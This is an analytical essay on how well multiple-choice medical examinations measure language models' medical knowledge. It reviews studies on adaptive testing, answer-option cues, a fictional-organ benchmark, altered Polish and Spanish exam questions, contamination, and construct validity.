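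Adaptive testing selects questions from a large collection to suit each candidate's level. In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models this way, using 2,815 unpublished questions from a Chinese national test for medical students. More than 40,000 students had already answered questions from the collection, so the team could estimate each question's difficulty.

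The method rests on item response theory, which gives the probability that a candidate of ability θ answers a question correctly as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger from weaker candidates. An average student has θ = 0, and a student one standard deviation better has θ = 1. On a typical question in this collection, with a near 1 and b near 0, the average student has a 50% chance of answering correctly. OpenAI's model o1, with an estimated θ of 2.25, has a 90% chance, and it got 90.7% of the whole collection right.

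A question reveals most about a candidate who has an even chance of answering it. Its information is a²P(1 − P), which is 0.25 for an even chance and about 0.086 for a 90% chance when a = 1. An average question therefore tells an examiner about a third as much about o1 as about an average student. The adaptive test works as follows:

1. Start with a question chosen at random.
2. After each answer, update the estimate of the model's ability.
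3. Choose the unused question that carries the most information at that estimate.
4. Stop when the standard error of the estimate falls to about 0.3.

The adaptive test used 37 questions per model on average, about 1.3% of the collection, and took eight minutes instead of nearly seven hours. Its estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full set. Zheng and colleagues also report that it put all 38 models in exactly the same order as the full set, which is harder to believe than the correlation. Many neighbouring models differed by only 0.01 or 0.02 on the full set, far less than the standard error, so some of them should have changed places by chance.

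Adaptive testing saved the fewest questions for the strongest models. Models of about average student ability needed 23 questions, while o1 needed 73. The collection has no questions hard enough for the three best models, whose abilities are above 2. Its hardest question has a difficulty of 1.44, and most are close to 0. An adaptive test should settle on questions that a candidate gets right about half the time, but o1 got 90.4% of its adaptive questions right, almost the same share as on the full set.

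Adaptive testing thus makes measurement more efficient, but it can measure higher ability only with harder questions whose difficulty is known. Students' answers are a poor way to establish that difficulty because, if students' abilities follow a normal curve, only about 1.2% of them, or 490 out of 40,000, are at o1's level or above. Experienced specialists could calibrate harder questions, but far fewer of them are available to take a test.

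## Whether a correct choice shows medical knowledge

Adaptive tests and harder questions make scores more precise, but they do not show how a model arrives at a correct answer. Anyone who takes a high score as a sign of clinical competence first assumes that the model chose the correct options because it knew the medicine. But the wording of the options may have given the answer away, the model may have matched the question to similar ones in its training text, or the training text may have contained the question itself. Researchers test these explanations by changing the questions and measuring whether the score changes.

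### Cues in the options

A cue is a feature of a question that helps someone pick the correct option without knowing the subject. When Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez built HEAD-QA, they measured two simple cues with programs that never read the question. One program always chose the option in the same position. On the Spanish version, its accuracy ranged from 22.1% for the fourth option to 24.7% for the third, compared with 23.8% for random choice, so position was almost useless as a cue. Correa-Guillén and colleagues note that the correct answer is slightly less often first or last, and that language models slightly favour the middle options.

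The other program always chose the longest option. It answered 28.1% of questions correctly, about 290 more than expected from random choice, which is too many to be luck. The usual explanation is that examiners have to make the correct option completely correct, and the qualifications make it longer. The rule worked best in psychology (30.6%) and hardly at all in medicine (24.9%). On the test papers of 2016 and 2017 it scored 30.5% overall, or about 50 points a paper under Spain's marking rules, far below any of the 2016 pass marks.

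Language models can use cues that are harder to define than length. Researchers test for these by hiding the question and showing the model only the options, as Li and colleagues may have done with KMQA in 2020. *PersianMedQA* (2025) reports such a test on medical questions in Persian and English. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview chose correctly 35.6% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. A model that knew about 14% of the answers without seeing the questions, and guessed the rest at random, would get about the same score.

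Given only the answer options, the model did best on medical ethics, with 46.8%. Options that mentioned informed consent or patient autonomy tended to be correct, and options such as withholding information from the patient were easy to reject. *PersianMedQA* treats this as recognition of moral vocabulary. That is only partly fair, because a student who rejects withholding information is using what an ethics course teaches. A score from the options alone therefore reflects both badly written distractors and real knowledge.

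A model can also score well by remembering questions from its training. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) found that some large models exceeded 50% accuracy with the question hidden. Their collection, *ReMedQA*, consists of altered versions of three standard medical datasets. The original questions have been public for years, so a model trained on them might recognise a question from its options. To separate the effect of cues from that of memory, researchers need new questions on a subject that no model can have learned in training.

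### Questions about an organ that does not exist

In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark around a fictional organ called the Glianorex. A physician invented the organ and wrote a short account of its discovery, anatomy, hormones and diseases. Two language models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each expanded this account into a textbook of about 35,000 words. The same models then used the textbooks to write 488 four-option questions in English, in the style of the USMLE, and translated them into French.

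Fourteen language models averaged 63.8% on the questions without seeing the textbooks. Two physicians, who had each completed at least one USMLE Step in the previous five years, each scored 27% on 100 of the English questions, about what guessing would give.

Griot and colleagues then gave the questions to another model, DeepSeek-V3, which scored 70.1% on the full questions and 46.5% when it saw only the answer options. Corrected for guessing, those scores are about 60% and 29%, so the options alone accounted for roughly half of the model's apparent knowledge. The rest came from the question stems, even though the diseases they described were fictional.

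The model's written reasoning gives some idea of how it did this. Sometimes it made up facts about the Glianorex, which usually led to a wrong answer. Sometimes it assumed that an autoimmune disease of the organ would behave like a real autoimmune disease. It also preferred highly specific options when the others were general, and its stated reason was that examiners tend to write correct answers that way. The options it chose were no longer than the others, so length was not the cue.

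The experiment shows that a language model can score far above chance on questions whose answers it could not know. It is less clear how far this applies to real examinations. Language models wrote these questions, and their writing may be easy for other language models to predict. Committees of human examiners probably leave fewer cues, though the two physicians noticed no problem with the questions and rated them 6.94 and 6.86 out of 7 for quality. The options-only score was also lower on the Persian questions (35.6%) than on the invented ones (46.5%), but the two scores came from different models.

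The comparison with physicians is weaker than it looks because the two physicians said they resorted to guessing, since much of the test asked them to recall made-up terms. A more persistent candidate could have used medical knowledge to reason by analogy with real diseases, as the model did. But the models' advantage is too large for lack of effort to explain all of it.

The models in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably find more cues. Among the models that Griot and colleagues tested, those with higher MedQA scores also tended to do better on the invented organ, and MedQA scores accounted for about 60% of the variation in scores on that organ. Part of what raises a MedQA score therefore also raises a score on questions about an organ that does not exist.

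### Replacing the correct option

Pattern recognition is a legitimate part of medicine, and doctors often diagnose a typical migraine that way. Freiwald, Salimi and colleagues (2014) sorted all 4,134 questions in Germany's licensing examinations from 2006 to 2012 to find out how much the examiners relied on pattern recognition to test applied clinical knowledge. A model that recognises migraine from the description does what the examiner wanted. But it may have learned only that certain descriptions go with certain answers, in which case it would fail if the expected answer were missing from the options.

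Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this by taking 100 questions from MedQA and replacing the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician reviewed the changed questions and confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. In the spring of 2025, six models answered both versions of these 68 questions, writing out their reasoning each time. The table gives the results for three of the models.

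| Model | Original questions | Correct option replaced | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 (92.6%) | 57 of 68 (83.8%) | 6 |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 65 of 68 (95.6%) | 54 of 68 (79.4%) | 11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 55 of 68 (80.9%) | 29 of 68 (42.6%) | 26 |

The other three models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) lost between 18 and 25 questions. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini lost the fewest. Both are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

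Bedi and colleagues argue that a model which truly reasons should score the same on both versions, because the clinical reasoning has not changed. This is too strict, because the changed version requires a candidate to be sure that each of the other options is wrong, while the original only requires recognising the best one. Licensing questions often ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, so when the best answer is missing, the second best may look acceptable. Human candidates would presumably lose points too, but Bedi and colleagues did not test any.

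Nearly a third of the questions failed the clinician's check, even though the substitution looks purely mechanical. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) describes a larger set of alterations to MedQA, including this one, and counts the replaced-answer items as effectively 100% valid because a fixed rule produces them. That assumption now looks doubtful. For three other kinds of alteration, two physicians examined 100 items each and judged 86% to 97% valid. Another flaw in the design is that it keeps only questions that a model has already answered correctly, so the model's score can only fall.

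The sample of Bedi and colleagues is also small, at 68 questions, and DeepSeek-R1's net loss is only six. The published confidence intervals are hard to rely on because every bound is a whole number of 74ths, so they seem to have been calculated from 74 questions instead of 68. The large losses of the weaker models are still convincing, since a fall from 55 correct answers to 29 is far outside what chance would produce.

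Changing a question's stem seems to lower models' accuracy less than changing its options. In *MedFuzz* (2024), one language model rewrote MedQA questions to mislead another, adding patient details that should not affect the answer. After five rounds, GPT-4 and Claude still scored close to 76.6%, the human average that the paper uses for comparison.

A model can also choose the correct answer but explain it badly. *Beyond Multiple-Choice Accuracy* (2024) examined GPT-4 Vision's explanations for its answers to picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model matched experts in accuracy, but roughly 30% of its correct answers came with flawed reasoning, most often because it had misread the image. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-4 Vision, but accuracy scores still give full credit for a right answer with a wrong explanation.

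### Four changes to Polish examinations

Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, tried altered questions on a much larger scale. Medical graduates in Poland need 56% on a final examination of 200 questions to gain the right to practise, although most aim for about 90% because the score also determines their specialist training. Lasik and colleagues combined this examination with the dentists' equivalent and the specialist examinations for doctors, pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians. They added over 15,000 questions to an earlier collection, for a total of 38,431, including 6,347 in English. Text-matching rules picked out 26,077 questions that suited one of four changes:

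1. Some questions list numbered statements and offer combinations of them as options. The researchers removed the combinations, so the model had to name every true statement.
2. Some questions include options such as "answers A and B are correct". The researchers removed these, and the model had to select every correct answer.
3. In other questions, they replaced the correct option with "none of the answers is correct".
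4. Where a question made sense without its options, they removed all of them and the model wrote its own answer.

One question about the complications of chemotherapy shows why the first change matters. It gives three statements, of which the first two are true. The options are "1, 2", "all of the above", "1, 3", "2 only" and "3 only". A candidate who knows that statement 3 is false can cross out three options. The remaining two both include statement 2, so the candidate then only has to judge statement 1. In the changed version, the candidate has to judge all three statements.

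Of the 21 models in the study, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B did best. Its average across all the examinations fell from 77.3% on the original questions to 47.0% after the first three changes. The table shows its results on the Polish final examination for doctors.

| Change | Same questions, original form | Changed form |
|---|---|---|
| Name every true statement | 84.0% | 62.8% |
| Select every correct answer | 82.5% | 55.3% |
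| Correct option replaced | 88.3% | 52.8% |

Lasik and colleagues conclude that ordinary multiple-choice scores do not reliably reflect medical competence. Scores fell sharply on their changed questions, but part of the fall comes from requiring a model to judge every statement correctly. A model that judges each statement correctly nine times in ten will get four statements all right only about 66% of the time if its errors are independent, which is close to Qwen's 62.8%. A model that knows most of the material could therefore show a fall of this size. The fall does mean that models could answer the original questions correctly despite some gaps in their knowledge. Human candidates can do the same, and Lasik and colleagues did not test any on the changed questions.

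The restricted answer format probably made the drops in scores larger. Wherever the software allowed it, Lasik and colleagues limited the output to option letters or statement numbers, so the models could not reason in writing. The results for Llama 3.3 70B, which also took the test by Bedi and colleagues, show how much this may matter. On questions with the correct option replaced, it scored 42.6% in that test, where it wrote out its reasoning, and 14.1% on the English version of the Polish final examination, where it could not. Its scores on the unchanged questions were nearly equal, at 80.9% and 82.6% respectively. The clinician's check in the test by Bedi and colleagues may explain some of the gap, since Lasik and colleagues describe no such check of their replaced-answer items.

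A model's score can also rise for reasons that have little to do with medicine. MediPhi, a small medical model, scored between 30% and 42% on the original Polish questions in the replaced-answer group and between 58% and 61% on the changed versions. Lasik and colleagues traced the increase to the model's tendency to choose "none of the answers is correct". On the English questions, its score fell to between 16% and 20%.

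Multiple-choice tests can also understate a model's knowledge. The earlier Polish benchmark ended its instruction with a sample answer, "Correct answer is B", and models leaned towards the letter in the sample. Lasik and colleagues removed the sample answer and restricted the output to valid answers, which raised the average scores of 18 of the 21 models. Meditron3-70B, another medical model, went from 2.6% to 71.9% on the English version of the final examination. Random guessing would score 20%, so the old score must have reflected a failure to produce answers in the right form.

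The study included no flagship commercial models such as Claude or GPT, which Lasik and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The models it tested were well behind the best of 2026, so the results don't show how far the accuracy of GPT-6.1 Sol, the top scorer on MedQA, would fall under the same changes.

### Taking the options away

The fourth Polish change removes the answer options, so they can't provide cues. One question describes a 36-year-old woman with heavy, painful but regular periods, tiredness, pale mucous membranes, frequent urination and a mass the size of a four-month pregnancy. The original version offers five options, each pairing a blood result with a diagnosis, and the correct one is anaemia and uterine myomas (benign growths in the womb). In the open version, the model has to come up with both the blood result and the diagnosis.

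Qwen3.5-122B again did best, averaging 63.1% on the open questions across the examinations. It averaged 75.1% on all the original multiple-choice questions, though the two figures cover different sets of questions. The drop of roughly 12 points is much smaller than the 30 points it lost on the other changes. The best model could therefore produce most of the answers without seeing the options, but the weaker models often could not. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 45.5% on the open questions and 65.8% on the originals.

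These scores depend on who marks the answers. Lasik and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as the marker, and had six medical experts mark a sample of answers from four weaker models. Of 743 answers, the experts accepted 220 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted 270, a difference of nearly 7 percentage points, so the scores on open questions are probably somewhat too high. Agreement between the two sets of marks, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

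A physician reviewed 74 cases in which an expert disagreed with a panel of AI judges. The judges tended to accept an answer that contained the expected words, even if it also said something false. They also tended to reject sensible answers that interpreted the question differently from the examiners. In three of the cases, the official answer was out of date. Removing the answer options takes away cues to the correct choice, but the answers must then be graded by AI judges, which make mistakes far more often than an answer key does.

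Zheng and colleagues left the questions unchanged and tested whether models that do well on multiple-choice questions also do well on open ones. They compared the ability estimates from their adaptive test with scores on 141 open medical questions based on real patient records and scenarios written by experts. Across 34 models, the correlation was about 0.83, whether OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or the medical model Baichuan-M3 marked the answers. They conclude that their multiple-choice scores are a robust stand-in for real medical knowledge and not just a sign of test-taking skill.

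A correlation of 0.83 is good evidence that the ranking of models carries over from one format to the other, but weaker evidence of medical knowledge. The models ranged from tiny ones that answered under a third of the multiple-choice questions correctly to ones that got about nine in ten right, and almost any two sensible tests would rank such different models in a similar order. Scores on MedQA and on the invented organ were also correlated, at about 0.77, although no model knew anything about the organ. The two studies tested different models, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a general ability to answer questions could produce most of either correlation.

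The correlation between models' scores with and without answer options would be the same even if every model lost 20 points without them. It also may not hold among the best models, which differ by only a few points. Cocchieri and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores overrate large models and underrate small ones. If so, the format also exaggerates the gap between them.

### Questions that the models have already seen

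Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training text. Companies train language models on huge collections of web pages. Anyone has been able to download MedQA since its publication, and its American questions were online even before that.

There is little direct evidence that models saw MedQA questions in training. Bedi and colleagues changed MedQA questions but did not test whether the models had seen the originals. A model that had memorised the original answers would lose points on the changed questions, but so would one that had learned a pattern. Med-Gemini's agreement with the official answers to faulty questions could come from memory or from training on similar questions. Contamination of MedQA is likely on general grounds, but its effect on scores is unknown.

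Lasik and colleagues checked in three ways whether models had already seen their Polish questions. First, they asked six models to pick out the original wording of a question from several altered copies. A model that has read the question should manage this more often than one that has not. They used 200 questions from each of three years of the doctors' and dentists' final examinations. From the results, they estimated that Qwen3.5-35B had seen about 9% of the questions from 2015, 6% from 2020 and 10% from 2026.

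The 2026 figure should have been close to zero, since Lasik and colleagues chose that paper because it could not have been in the training text. The quiz evidently gives false positives, perhaps because an altered question sounds less natural than the original, so the 9% for the 2015 paper may not reflect any contamination. The results are consistent with a low level of contamination but do not measure it well.

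The second check was a web search for questions from the autumn 2023 papers. For the doctors' final examination, the search returned 194 pages, and GPT-5-mini classified 169 of them as containing the same question. Only 36 also gave the correct answer, since many of the pages belonged to paid learning sites that hide it. For the specialist examination, the search found no page with both the question and the correct answer. The search covered only the top result, so it will have missed other copies.

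The third check compared scores across years. If models had memorised older examinations, they should do worse on those published after their training. Lasik and colleagues saw no decline on the English versions of the doctors' and dentists' examinations, and 2026 did not stand out. This is the best evidence of the three because it directly tests the effect of contamination on scores. It suggests that memory of particular questions explains little of the models' success on the Polish examinations. MedQA may be different because it is much better known.

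*PeruMedQA* (2025) tested language models on 8,380 questions from Peruvian medical exams, and no model answered 190 of them correctly. The paper reports that such questions became more frequent, from 14.74% in 2018 to 21.05% in 2025, as one would expect if models had seen the older exams. But those percentages equal 28 and 40 out of 190, so they seem to be shares of the 190 questions, not of each year's exam. They would then show a rise only if the two exams were about the same length.

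### Examinations held after training

The most reliable way to rule out contamination is to test a model on questions written after it was trained. New examination papers also have the advantage that professional examiners wrote them for people. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports tests of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4 on 793 questions from Japan's national medical examinations of 2019 and 2025. The four models scored between 95.6% and 97.2%. The 2019 questions could have been in the training text of all four. The 2025 questions are more informative for any model whose training text ended before that examination took place. Although the scores combine both years, they are too high for any of the models to have done very badly on the 2025 questions.

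Another option is to test models on secret questions. The best models still did well on the unpublished questions that Zheng and colleagues used. But testing a commercial model requires sending the questions to the company that runs it, so they may not stay secret through many rounds of testing.

Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested six leading models on MedEvalArena, a benchmark that can be regenerated with new questions whenever they are needed. New questions solve contamination, but if language models write them, they may contain the sort of cues that made the questions about the invented organ easy.

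Official papers avoid both problems, and new ones appear every year. In January 2027, Spain's examiners will set 200 new questions in medicine, which will be unseen by any model that has finished training by then and has no web access. At 95% accuracy, the margin of error on 200 questions is about three points either way, which is too wide to rank the best models but narrow enough to detect a fall of ten points from earlier papers. Before the paper spreads online, researchers could also remove the options from the same questions, or replace the correct options after a doctor's check. This would give them a test without memorised answers, and they could compare the results with those of human candidates who had sat the original version.

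## Whether a score means the same for a machine as for a person

Doctors who score well on licensing examinations may tend to be good doctors, but a model that scores well may not be good at medicine, even if the paper is new and the model had no help from memorised answers or the wording of the options. Psychologists have studied what test scores are evidence of since the 1950s, and their work gives reasons to doubt that a score supports the same conclusion about a machine as about a person.

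### A questionnaire for depression

Depression is a construct, a trait that testers can only infer from its effects. Doctors often use the Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire, and treat a high total as a sign of severe depression. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what its users take it to measure.

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, use a depression questionnaire to explain how testers check validity. Testers can compare scores with something outside the test, such as a psychiatrist's diagnosis or later suicide attempts. They can also compare the questions with the condition itself. A 1982 review found that the questionnaire properly covered six of the nine official criteria for depression, partly covered changes in sleep and eating, and left out agitation.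 Finally, testers can check that scores rise and fall with other measures of depression but not with measures of unrelated traits.

Theorists now mostly follow the psychologist Samuel Messick, who treated validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a score, not of the test itself. On a depression questionnaire, a cancer patient who sleeps badly, eats little and is always tired may get the same total as a depressed person, and a doctor who drew the same conclusion from both totals would be wrong. That conclusion can still be valid for the people on whom researchers tested the questionnaire. Likewise, evidence that an examination works for medical graduates is not yet evidence that it works for language models.

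### What scores predict about doctors

There is evidence that doctors' scores predict whether their patients survive a hospital stay. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, linked the USMLE scores of 1,744 doctors to 150,907 patients in Pennsylvania hospitals. The patients had a heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic lung disease or a stroke, and 2.7% of them died in hospital. After adjustment for differences among patients, doctors and hospitals, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of death (95% interval 1% to 11%). At that death rate, this is roughly one fewer death per 630 patients.

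Exam scores have a stronger link to disciplinary records. In a 2017 American analysis, 1.3% of doctors had received at least one official sanction, and scoring one standard deviation higher on Step 2 Clinical Knowledge was associated with about 25% lower odds of a sanction. Scores on Step 1, which tests basic science, did not improve the prediction once the analysis took Step 2 into account. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* reports that poor results in two postgraduate examinations also predict sanctions in Britain.

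Certification examinations, which doctors take after specialist training, give similar results. ABIM's *certification exam scores for new doctors are associated with fewer deaths* summarises a study of 6,898 new hospital doctors by the American Board of Internal Medicine, which sets the examination. Patients whose doctor scored in the top quarter were 8% less likely to die within a week of admission, and 9% less likely to return to hospital within a week of discharge, than those whose doctor scored in the bottom quarter. Supervisors' ratings of the same doctors during training showed no such link.

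Individual doctors vary widely around these averages. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* describes a study in which patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter were 17% more likely to receive all three recommended checks for diabetes. Yet even doctors with very high scores met all three standards only 40% of the time.

None of these studies assigned patients to doctors at random, so they cannot prove that the knowledge behind the score saved lives. The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024), a critique of an earlier analysis of the Pennsylvania data, objects that a team, not one doctor, treats each hospital patient. High scores also help graduates get into better residencies, which might account for any later difference in their patients. The critique adds that candidates' fees paid for the earlier analysis, and that nobody outside the examination's owners has the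 scores needed to repeat it. Researchers at NBME, one of the owners, also produced the 2025 analysis.

The objection about other causes is convincing, and the newer analysis lends it some support. Patients of doctors who had trained abroad had 17% lower odds of death, about three times the difference associated with one standard deviation in scores. Doctors who manage to move to the United States are a selected group, so few people would conclude that foreign medical schools are better. Similar selection could explain part of the link between scores and deaths. Abulela and colleagues also found that differences between doctors accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the risk of death, compared with 12% for differences between hospitals.

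However, the studies probably understate the value of the pass mark, because they include only licensed doctors. People who never passed the USMLE could not get a licence, and if they had practised, their patients would presumably have fared worse.

### Why the inference works for people

Shoe size predicts reading ability among schoolchildren, because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons, but it does not among adults. An examination score is a far better indicator of a doctor's ability, since doctors use some of the knowledge it tests, but part of its predictive power probably arises in the same way. By the time graduates can answer most of the questions, they have usually spent years on hospital wards, where they have taken histories from frightened or confused patients, seen mild cases turn serious, and learned when to call a senior colleague. The examination tests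 little of this directly, but people who score well have usually had the experience too.

Few candidates could memorise tens of thousands of questions, so understanding how a disease works is often the easiest way to remember its signs. A language model has been trained on far more medical text than any person could read, and has never examined a patient. It may therefore match a doctor's score without the abilities that doctors with that score usually have.

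The questions about the Glianorex, an invented organ, are the clearest example of a score meaning different things for people and machines. The physicians scored near chance, and we can rightly conclude that they knew nothing about the organ. The models scored much higher, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that they knew a good deal about it.

### Twelve model set-ups on Spain's 2026 papers

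If models were just stronger candidates, they should find the same questions hard as people do. García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions*, tested this on the 839 valid items in Spain's January 2026 specialty-entry papers in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, each with a neutral prompt and with a prompt that cast the model as an expert. They ran each of the twelve set-ups once.

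| | Medicine | Nursing | Psychology | Pharmacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid items | 203 | 220 | 210 | 206 |
| Best set-up overall (GPT-5.2, high effort, neutral prompt) | 99.5% | 90.5% | 92.4% | 97.1% |
| Average of the twelve set-ups | 95.9% | 92.9% | 89.8% | 94.6% |
| Average candidate, ignoring blanks | 67.7% | 61.7% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| Correlation between human and machine item facility | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.38 |

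The best set-up answered 795 of the 839 items correctly, or 94.8%. The averages cover the 828 items that had both results from candidates and a usable answer from every set-up, which is why the average for the twelve set-ups appears to beat the best one in nursing.

Ten nursing items account for that oddity. They referred to pictures that the researchers had not supplied, and no candidates' results were available for them. The published counts imply that eleven set-ups gave 110 answers to these items, all of them wrong, whereas random guessing should have produced about 27 correct answers. A fault in how the software handled the items therefore seems more likely than a lack of knowledge. On the other 828 items, the best set-up scored 95.9%.

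García-Hidalgo and colleagues calculated each item's facility, the share of test-takers who answer it correctly, once for the candidates and once for the twelve set-ups. They compared the two orderings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two lists put the items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.40 (95% interval 0.34 to 0.45).

The correlation could not have gone much above 0.69, because all twelve set-ups answered the same 668 of the 828 items correctly, and those items tie as the easiest. This limit would hold even if the models had missed exactly the items that candidates found hardest, in the same order of difficulty.

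To allow for this ceiling, the researchers simulated models that differ from the candidates only in being better. In the simulation, a model's odds of answering an item correctly are the candidates' odds multiplied by a fixed factor. With a factor of 12, for example, a model would have about an 84% chance on an item that 30% of candidates get right, and a 98% chance on one that 80% get right. The researchers chose the factor so that the simulated models matched the real ones in average accuracy. Over 2,000 runs, the predicted correlation was 0.63, with a 95% range of 0.59 to 0.66, and no run produced a correlation as low as 0.40.

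The mismatch is easiest to see in the hard questions. All twelve set-ups correctly answered 147 items that fewer than half of the candidates got right, about three times the 51 that the simulation predicted. The models were better at some hard questions than a candidate of the same overall ability would be, and so must have been worse at some easier ones.

The predicted correlation of 0.63 may be a little high. Six of the twelve set-ups were the same GPT-5.2 model with different settings. Related set-ups tend to succeed and fail together, so twelve similar ones measure difficulty less precisely than twelve independent ones would. García-Hidalgo and colleagues don't mention allowing for this in their simulation. The observed correlation stayed between 0.31 and 0.40 when they changed which set-ups they included, so the gap between the two correlations is unlikely to disappear altogether.

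Models and candidates were more alike in their mistakes. When models got an item wrong, 63.7% of their answers were the wrong option most popular with candidates. Among candidates who got those items wrong, the share was 64.9%.

Cues in the wording also did little to explain the models' scores. Always choosing the longest option would have scored 34.6% overall and 39.4% in medicine, where the same rule scored only 24.9% on the papers of 2013 to 2017. But the models scored only 1.6 points higher on items that a simple program could solve from such surface features than on the rest, and adjusting for how hard people found the items removed this difference.

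Items with pictures were harder for the models. In medicine, where the researchers supplied the images, the set-ups averaged 89.9% on picture items and 96.6% on the others. In nursing and pharmacy, where the researchers withheld the images, the averages were 71.2% and 95.1%, excluding the ten nursing items with the apparent fault. Each comparison includes only 24 picture items. The 71.2% average without images also suggests that many of these questions can be answered from the text, as can some of the picture questions in MedQA.

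García-Hidalgo and colleagues are careful about what follows. They describe four steps from an answer sheet to a decision, based on the work of the measurement theorist Michael Kane:

1. **From answers to a score.** Their data support this step, because they compared each answer with the official key.
2. **From this score to scores on other papers and occasions.** They call this uncertain, since they ran each set-up once on a single year's papers.
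3. **From examination scores to professional competence.** They did not test this.
4. **From competence to a decision, such as letting a model advise patients.** They did not test this either.

The researchers add that the simulation rules out only a uniform advantage over candidates, so other explanations based on a single ability remain possible. They also could not exclude that the models had seen the questions or similar ones. They stress that the results do not invalidate the examinations for human candidates. The study's funder, Healthcademia, runs its own chatbot, which the researchers left out of the comparison. The chatbot scored 80.4%, below all twelve set-ups.

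### Proposals to test the tests

Alaa and colleagues argue that researchers should check medical benchmarks as psychologists check questionnaires. In the 100 most cited papers on medical language models over five years, they found that 60% of studies relied on benchmarks made from examinations, most often MedQA. They write that testers refined licensing examinations over decades, by observing people, as proxies for a person's readiness to practise. They see "no compelling reason" to expect the same examinations to work for language models.

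They propose that the builders of a benchmark state which ability it measures, and that hospitals check that claim against their own records. A hospital would run the benchmark and the matching real cases on its own computers and publish only the results, so no patient data would leave the building. Researchers, who now rank models, could then also rank benchmarks by how closely their results match those on real cases.

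Alaa and colleagues tried this on MedQA with records from a large academic hospital. For each question, they took the drug or diagnosis in the correct answer and found ten doctors' notes that had the same drug or diagnosis in the patient's plan. They then tested seven models on the questions and the notes. GPT-4 scored 71% on MedQA and 28% on the notes, while Llama 3 scored 54% and 48%. Across the seven models, the correlation between the two sets of scores is about −0.06, which is close to zero, though Alaa and colleagues call the link "modest".

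This trial shows that hospitals could do such checks, but it is a weak measure of MedQA's validity. It included only seven models, GPT-4 often gave no answer to the real cases, and the notes had no answer options. A question and a note that mention the same drug may also have little else in common. The more useful findings are that MedQA emphasizes diagnosis at the expense of treatment, and that the real notes mention far more medical concepts than its vignettes do, with many of the concepts in the notes irrelevant to the decision.

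Deborah Raji, who worked on that paper, also wrote an article in *NEJM AI* with Roxana Daneshjou and Emily Alsentzer, calling for researchers to stop relying on examination benchmarks. According to Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, they argue that the tests leave out the complexity of real cases and the knowledge of nurses and other staff, and cannot assess different kinds of clinical task. Raji told the magazine that optimism based on these scores was leading people to try the systems on real patients. Better tests would start from how hospitals use the models, including the questions that staff type in and the failures they notice.

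The concern about deployment is reasonable, but parts of the argument go too far. The objection about nurses is fair against MedQA but not against HEAD-QA, which includes Spain's nursing exams. Raji told the magazine that multiple-choice questions do not indicate even real doctors' performance, but the studies of deaths and sanctions suggest that they do, though weakly. The better argument is that this weak link between scores and performance was found in doctors, and nobody has shown that it holds for machines.

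### The case for the examination

Defenders can accept most of this and still argue that an examination can exclude weak systems, even if it cannot certify strong ones. Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, recalls that the company OpenEvidence announced a perfect score on the USMLE for its medical AI tool. He asks whether people would have dismissed the examination if the tool had done badly, or taken the result as a weakness to fix. Most would surely see a weakness. A system that cannot choose an antibiotic for meningitis from four options lacks something a doctor needs, though a system that can choose one may still lack other things.

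Low scores need careful interpretation, since a model can fail only because it gives its answers in the wrong form, as Meditron3-70B did on the Polish examination. OpenEvidence's own tool got 82.6% on the 172 medicine items for which García-Hidalgo and colleagues had its answers, below every set-up in their main comparison. This does not contradict its perfect USMLE score, since the examinations differ in language and national guidelines, but it is a reason to test such a tool on local questions before using it in Spain. Nearly all the leading models pass easily, so the examination now excludes few of them.

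A difference between the questions that models and people find hard does not prove that models are less able. Unlike a person, a calculator finds 7 × 8 and 7,919 × 6,841 equally easy, but it is still good at arithmetic. In the Spanish study, each question that at least 80% of candidates got right was also answered correctly by at least half of the set-ups. The simulation predicted this too, so the result is not evidence of a special strength, but it does count against the worry that models fail basic questions while getting difficult ones right.

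The calculator also shows the limit of this defence. A child who does long multiplication correctly has probably learned something about numbers, and a teacher can expect the child to cope with related problems, such as working out how much paint a wall needs. The calculator multiplies better than the child but cannot work out what to multiply, so the teacher's inference does not apply to it. Similarly, the Spanish scores are good evidence that the models answer examination questions better than most candidates, but a hospital cannot use the Pennsylvania figures to predict what would happen to patients treated by a model with a high score.

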